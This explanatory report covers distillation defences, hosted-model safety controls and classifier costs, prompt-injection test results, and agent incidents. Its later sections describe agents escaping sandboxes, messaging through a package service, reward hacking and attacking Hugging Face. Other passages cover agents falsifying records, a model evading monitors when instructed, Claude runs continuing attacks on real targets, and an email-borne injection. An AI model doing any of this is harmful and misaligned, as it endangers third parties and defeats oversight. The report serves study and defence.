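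Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handled ten million legitimate requests would still block 10,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that customers blocked by mistake may find this hard to accept.

Even a 99% cut can leave useful material. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the exchanges in the February allegations contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 15 to 40 billion, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model imitates good answers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentages apply to reasoning tokens and Lambert's estimate covers whole exchanges.

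OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reported a larger improvement on an internal test. Six attacking models tried to extract reasoning and adapted their methods to the system's responses. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If attacks were independent, a distiller would need about 500 attempts to extract each reasoning trace from an earlier request, up from about two, and each attempt would give OpenAI another chance to notice.

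### Whether hiding outputs slows competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves measured how much reasoning leaks from their systems. It is harder to establish whether the leaks helped competitors build better models.

OpenAI tested this more directly by training two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw the summaries that ordinary users get. After the first round of training, the copy trained on the reasoning usually did better. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after further reinforcement learning, that copy led only when both could use the most computing tested, and did worse than the other with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills for cyberattacks. The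 study gives that some support, but it also suggests that a student can learn a great deal from summaries and answers. Distillers can even train a separate model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from them.

According to CNAS, nobody has measured distillation's effect on a real competitor because that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles, perhaps because science and programming skills are easier to distil, or perhaps because developers chose to work on skills that customers pay for. CNAS still thinks distillation matters a lot, largely because capable companies would hardly take so much trouble over something that didn't work. This is reasonable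 evidence that distillation helps, but little evidence of how much. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* adds that a developer may use a teacher for one small step in a long process, which makes its contribution hard to isolate.

Better defences at one company may also send distillers to another. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK, relaying the reports, says Anthropic's restrictions pushed the two labs to it, but that the claims rest largely on anonymous sources and remain unverified. If the claims are true, Anthropic's 90 to 99% reduction overstates the effect on the distillers, who replaced at least some of the lost data. A distiller can also train on the outputs of an open-weight model that was itself trained on Claude's.

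Open models' progress before the autumn of 2026 is a poor test of whether hiding works, because distillers could often extract the hidden reasoning. Models trained after the new defences would be a fairer test, but US chip controls tightened at about the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that DeepSeek was struggling with hidden reasoning. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much each restriction contributed.

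### Competition and safety

Mark Zuckerberg defended distillation in an August 2026 essay, writing that it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He argued that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself on distillation. At the time, the Trump administration was promising to crack down on distillation by Chinese companies.

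The argument that people should be free to learn from a model's published output has some merit. Closed developers trained their own models on text that other people had written, so they are badly placed to claim that such learning is wrong in itself. Broad restrictions could also hurt researchers and small companies that distil models harmlessly. But a freedom to learn from what people can observe does not oblige a provider to reveal its model's reasoning, or justify opening thousands of accounts under false names.

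Meta also has an interest in the outcome. It planned to publish Muse Spark's weights, so it had less to lose from copying than its closed competitors. It had distilled Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. This shows that distillation is useful, but nobody disputes Meta's right to use it here because Meta owned both models.

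Developers want to prevent distillation because it lets competitors sell similar abilities without paying the full cost of developing them. Distillation is also a safety risk, because the copy may have the original model's abilities without its safeguards. A system-level safeguard, such as a filter on Anthropic's servers, does not transfer to the copy. The copy could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data contained refusals, but a distiller can delete them. OpenAI gives the example of a distilled model that assists with cyberattacks the original would have refused to support.

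Anthropic cites GLM-5.3 as a real case of distillation, saying Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop it. A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The centre's assessment is evidence that the model is capable, but it does not show how much of that capability came from distillation.

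Developers have both safety and commercial reasons to prevent copying. If a competitor distilled Claude and then added excellent safeguards, the safety objection would mostly disappear, but the competitor would still be breaking Anthropic's terms. Those terms therefore protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. The safety reason is strongest for cybersecurity and biology, but providers also hide the reasoning behind an answer about an electricity bill. They may do so partly because reasoning skills carry over from one subject to another, but it also benefits them commercially.

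Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. The company evidently takes the threat seriously, but either reason would justify giving up that revenue. CNAS points out that helping a competitor can cost a developer more than the competitor pays for API use.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Some ordinary research takes much more work when a provider hides a model's probabilities. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model's advice on whether to interview a job applicant depends on the applicant's name. The model gives "yes" a probability of 70% with one name and 67% with another. If the provider returned the probabilities, two requests would reveal the difference. From text alone, the researcher would need about 1,900 replies for each name to clearly distinguish the three-point gap from chance. Anthropic also associates sending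 thousands of nearly identical requests with distillation, so an honest study could look like distillation.

When a provider hides a model's reasoning and shows only a summary, researchers cannot tell how often the summary omits relevant steps, no matter how many requests they send. Suppose an assistant comparing electricity tariffs finds no bill for March and writes in its hidden reasoning that it will use February's figure instead. The user sees only that it "compared twelve months of bills" and cannot discover the substitution from the summary. To measure such omissions, researchers would need the summary and the full reasoning from the same runs, and only the provider has both.

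O’Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents. He concedes that written reasoning is not completely reliable, but says it often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If a summary omits an agent's decision to ignore an instruction, the operator may learn of it only after the agent has deleted a file or sent a payment.

Anthropic has gone further in hiding how it treats some requests. Willison (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company announced safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. These would make the model less effective without telling the user. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who triggered these safeguards could mistake the weakened answers for Claude's normal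 performance. Anthropic said its interventions against distillation, by contrast, would be visible.

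## What safety controls a hosted system makes possible

Hosting also lets a developer control who uses a model and what they do with it, which is the main safety argument for keeping weights closed. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described and named this approach. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can run. Structured access lets people use the tool without receiving the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

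Publishing only some of the information about a model doesn't control its use as well as hosting it does. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either couldn't run it or found replacement code online and could then do anything with it. Shevlane thinks this problem is general, because no amount of how-to information lets people do only beneficial things. He regards OpenAI's release of the smaller GPT-2 models as selective publication and GPT-3's API as an early case of structured access.

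Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use the system and for what. Modification controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to get around the use controls. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the modification controls, so any user can then remove the use controls.

### Why a model cannot judge every request

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model often lacks the information it needs to tell good uses from bad ones. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may contain only a reminder of a close deadline and a request to open a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all.

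Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, protect people no matter who wrote a message or which model they used. They therefore thought that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety, so their argument supports hosted systems only in part. They did see one notable advantage in hosting, because it lets a provider review an account's past requests. An analyst can learn more from hundreds of requests than from one, and can compare them with an attack that has already happened.

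They also allowed exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, which it makes sense to train a model to refuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to work out which in each case. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and developers of hosted systems now use both kinds of protection.

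### The controls in order

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for a program that exploits a flaw in a water company's control software. The person may be a criminal or a tester the company hired, and both could send identical requests.

Identity checks can separate the two people before either sends a request. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two levels of access for approved security workers. Applicants verify their identity and make legal statements about their work, and individual users must log in with a physical security key. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models without the system-level filters on cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work.

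OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with the filters removed through Daybreak Blue. The difference was small because Sol's training led it to refuse nearly all of these requests. OpenAI therefore had to train a different model for approved testers, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. The filters may matter more for routine defensive work, the use OpenAI recommends for Daybreak Blue.

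An input filter, usually a smaller model, then estimates whether the request belongs to a banned category. It can stop an obvious case before the main model starts work. Like the main model, a filter that receives only the text cannot tell the tester from the criminal.

If the request passes, the main model may still refuse it because of its post-training. An output filter checks the text as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway, which helps when a harmless-looking question leads to a dangerous answer.

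Developers can monitor usage for patterns that no single request would show, such as an account asking about the software of one water company after another. Some of this monitoring happens after the user has the answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about an AI chip, notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety checks separately from the reply to avoid delaying it. If such a check finds a problem after the reply is sent, OpenAI can suspend the account but can't take the answer back.

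Finally, a provider can correct or withdraw the whole model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but existing copies would keep working.

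Most of the other controls also depend on the provider holding the weights.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider approves, limits or bans accounts | Nobody has to approve the user |
| Input and output filters | Run on the provider's servers | The user can switch them off |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Still part of the model, but further training can remove them |
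| Usage monitoring | Covers the provider's customers | Stops when people run the model themselves |
| Correction and withdrawal | The provider replaces the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |

A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still filter and monitor its customers' requests. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested requiring every host of open or closed models to monitor and report misuse. That would cover many ordinary users, but not people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

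A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. This protection is harder to undo because the model has less dangerous knowledge for a user to restore. Casper and colleagues report that some studies greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks this way. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But a test on gpt-oss found filtering ineffective. Filtering is particularly hard for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

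### What one deployed system costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules for what it allows and forbids, uses them to generate example conversations and trains the filters on those conversations. According to *Exstill*, the first published version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

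Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper system. It begins with a linear probe, a short formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing. At each token, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of Claude's internal values at that point, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages recent scores so that one odd word does not stop a harmless reply. In a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe like this would take about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter filter would take about 8 billion calculations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

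When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the whole exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others by paying testers to attack each one. They counted a serious failure when a tester got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

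| System | Cost relative to previous generation | Traffic refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

If the previous generation added about 24% to running costs, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. *Exstill* reports a similar estimate from Anthropic, roughly 1% of computing.

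The 0.05% refusal rate includes requests the system correctly refused, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is lower. But mistakes can still make up most of the refusals. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks help with such a weapon. Ten million requests would then include 100 dangerous ones, and the system would refuse 5,000 requests in total. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous ones, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

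Those mistakes probably affect mostly scientists. In an earlier experiment, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A virologist could therefore be refused far more often than the average suggests, while most customers are never refused.

The safety result is promising but rests on few failures. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's failure rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic ran the tests on its own system, and the results cover only these four kinds of weapon.

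### Why a second filter helps less than it seems to

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either can block a request by itself. The share that gets through is the share the first filter misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses.

Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together let through 1% if their errors are independent. If the second filter misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through, which is 50 out of 1,000 harmful requests instead of 10. A developer that tests the filters separately will not notice the difference, because each filter misses 100 of the 1,000 in both cases. The developer has to run both filters on the same requests and count the ones that both miss.

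A third filter that also misses half of what remains would bring the share down to 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for three independent filters.

Filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same attacks. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the scores from the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. A developer can therefore gain more by adding a different kind of filter than by adding another good one of the same kind.

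Developers also save money by running filters in sequence, so that the expensive one checks only what the cheap one flags. The system then blocks a harmful request only if both filters flag it. If each independently misses 10% of harmful requests, the system catches 81% (90% × 90%) and misses 19%, which is worse than either filter alone. Developers can reduce these misses by setting the cheap filter to flag requests more readily, even if many are harmless. If it then misses only 1% of harmful requests, the system misses about 11%. This is why Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to the next filter, though the system refuses only 0.05%.

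### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used nearly all these controls when it released GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

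The generally released version refuses advanced security work, including writing programs that prove a flaw exists by exploiting it, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave the full capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

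OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of requests designed to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provide a second layer of protection. If they missed 10% of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, about 0.9% of the full set would get through both layers. If they missed half, about 4% would. *Path to Astra* does not report how often the classifiers miss these requests, so the 91.5% measures only Astra's refusals, not the combined protection.

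Some controls depend on the account. When OpenAI judges a user to be higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of requests and monitoring covers more of the user's earlier activity. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the provider gives the model information that isn't in the request.

Another set of monitors looks for unauthorised actions, whether or not the user meant any harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that these monitors cover all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". They rely partly on Astra's written reasoning, which has become less dependable. Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did, and when OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra otherwise broke security restrictions less often than Sol.

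The precautions also inconvenience honest customers. OpenAI warned that its system might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. A company that runs an agent overnight through the API could find the job unfinished in the morning.

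OpenAI decides who counts as a legitimate defender, and Fortune reported that it also sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with something to sell. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argued that publishing weights gives people the freedom to use a model but no say in how anyone else uses it, and that those who already have power often benefit most.

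This is a fair reply to people who see publishing weights as a form of democracy. But a small security firm that OpenAI has turned away would still benefit from being free to use a model. Outsiders also can't judge whether OpenAI chose its testers fairly, because it hasn't named them.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes weights can also restrict access at first. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive features for approved security partners. Once the weights were public,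 however, people could run GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's approval.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open weights have "no undo button". A hosted provider can start with loose rules and tighten them after something goes wrong, but an open developer has to be right before release about uses it may not foresee and tools other people will build later. Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to open a model only after showing they can manage its risks.

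Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives the developer time to observe how people misuse it. Two weeks is a short time for this, whereas Meta had about six months with Muse Spark.

Some of the difference in safety between open and closed models comes from how they are trained rather than from releasing weights. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cybersecurity and in biology with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more, which would have stopped some casual misuse but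 not a user who was able and willing to retrain it.

### Whether control only buys time

If a comparable open model appears within months, restricting a closed one only delays the spread of its capabilities. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview fits this objection. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the model to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which benefits when open competitors look dangerous, but other estimates of the gap are similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers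 say*, and Epoch AI's estimate was a few months longer.

Even a short delay can prevent harm if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues say defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. How much this helped depends on how quickly software companies fixed them. If companies fixed 10% of the remaining vulnerabilities each month, they would have fixed 41% after five months. At 30% a month, they would have fixed 83%.

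A repair also has to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Faster updates would therefore make any head start for defenders more useful and would help against attackers, whichever model they use.

The delay also restarts with each stronger model. GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks on a timed test, according to figures published with its launch, while Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 completed 247. Controls on Mythos 5 could still keep some abilities from the public, even though GLM-5.3 had already made others available. A delay is more useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can permanently repair a flaw, than in areas without a comparable repair.

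A good way to decide which restrictions to keep is to ask, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. In 2024 they judged that open models' ability to find software flaws added little risk. That judgement is out of date now that models can build complete attacks, but the question is still the right one. Once an equally capable open model exists, a hosted system's refusals prevent much less harm but inconvenience defenders as much as before.

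### Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model

This drawback became clear in July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and first sent it to leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

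Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could analyze the attacker's data and the stolen credentials without sending them outside the company's systems. The model helped it reconstruct the attack, identify which credentials were stolen and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

*When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, argued that the attack ran counter to some closed developers' claims that open models were a danger and their own guarded models were the defence. People using a closed model had caused the attack, other closed models had failed to help, and an open model had helped. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that leading closed models were dangerous to rely on during an attack, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). His business is built around open models,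 so he has an interest in this conclusion. His company's report is more cautious, saying the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack.

The incident is strong evidence against filters that judge only the text of a request, and weaker evidence against hosted controls in general. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue, which it announced less than a month later, supports incident response and the analysis of malicious software without the usual filters. But a company needs approval first, and the middle of an attack is a bad time to apply. Even an approved company would have to send the stolen credentials and the attacker's data to OpenAI. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself.

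## What can go wrong when a model is given tools

OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because OpenAI had connected them to other software. When a model without tools gives a wrong answer, a person decides whether to act on it, but a tool-augmented system may send a payment or delete a file before anyone has read its reasoning. So the system can be less safe than the model alone, even if the model makes no more mistakes with tools than without them.

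### A hostile email

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, includes a line telling any AI that reads it to send the latest salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The harness puts the worker's request and the stranger's message into one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow the user and ignore such lines, but the training doesn't always work. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read instead of sending them to the model directly.

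If the model follows the stranger's line, the damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do.

| The assistant's permissions | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Read the morning's messages | A misleading summary |
| Read all the worker's files as well | A summary that shows private details, but only to the worker |
| Draft emails for the worker to approve | A leak, if the worker approves without looking |
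| Send emails without asking | A leak that the worker may never notice |

Asking a worker for approval protects them only if they read each request. Someone who has approved fifty harmless drafts may not look closely at the next one, and an assistant that asks about everything doesn't save much time. Developers are therefore tempted to let the assistant act without asking.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that could expose data without any action by the user. Anthropic points out that agents that control a web browser are open to more kinds of abuse because they can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

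### How often hidden instructions work

Testers plant instructions in web pages, files or messages and count how often the model follows them. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate was 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

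Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, just as sampling many answers raises a developer's chance of getting a good one. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some situations were very hard to attack and others were easy. A real attacker can look for the easy ones, so the lower rates are only partly reassuring.

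The same model can also be much safer with one set of tools than with another. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

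In Anthropic's browser tests, an attacker that adapted its methods had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. These rates are shares of individual attacks, so they can't be compared with the 57.1% figure, which counts an attacker as successful if any of 200 attempts works.

Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to Cross, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 2.87% of the time, while direct attempts to override its instructions succeeded 0.01% of the time.

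A system can have a serious weakness even if every attack in a test fails. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). He set up a website so that the model's own reasonable-looking steps led it to run his code, and he never told it to do anything harmful.

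Bad luck can't explain the difference. If the 720 runs had been independent samples of the attacks that Auto Mode would face, zero successful attacks would make a true success rate above about 0.4% unlikely. The test failed to predict Rehberger's attack because it included nothing similar. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges a related problem. The company's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used tests, so it trained a model to invent new attacks.

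Developers also differ in how much evidence they publish. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had reported results for four kinds of tool use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. In December, Gray Swan began publishing its own results for many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

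Closed models did not do better on everything. Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Among closed models, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Reward hacking can happen without a hostile message, and it was behind the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work for customers, to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate with one another.

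The boundary failed at an internal service from which all the agents could fetch software packages. Agents used it to leave one another messages and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one group of machines.

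METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how the agents worked together. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in. About 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

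Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR says, more specifically, that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. By METR's account, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the program to read their records and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag.

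As with the hostile email, agents using the message board acted on text from outside their assigned task. They did so even though their written reasoning showed they knew the attack was out of scope. METR thinks they may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to channels it had never approved.

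### Missed warnings and later changes

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents began leaving notes in the package service in May, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but staff decided not to stop the run. The service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. The company rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

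OpenAI has since removed the package service from the research environment and cut back outbound connections. Risky code must now run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI is also extending its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

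OpenAI says its customer safeguards would have caught the attack. In preliminary tests, the harness and standing instructions from Codex reduced attempts to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. OpenAI says its new monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI based both claims on tests it designed after it knew what had happened. METR did not assess the safeguards, though it thought the usual cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

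METR's account also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read about 1,300 very long records. Agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of those records, although the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious experiments. The investigation also covered a narrow period, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, because OpenAI excluded the events in May and the later break-in to its own systems. METR provides strong evidence of how the agents cooperated during the attack, but OpenAI remains the main source on the missed warnings.

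### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the test environments, had left the internet connection open.

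Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered whether it might be on the real internet, reasoned that it was not, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

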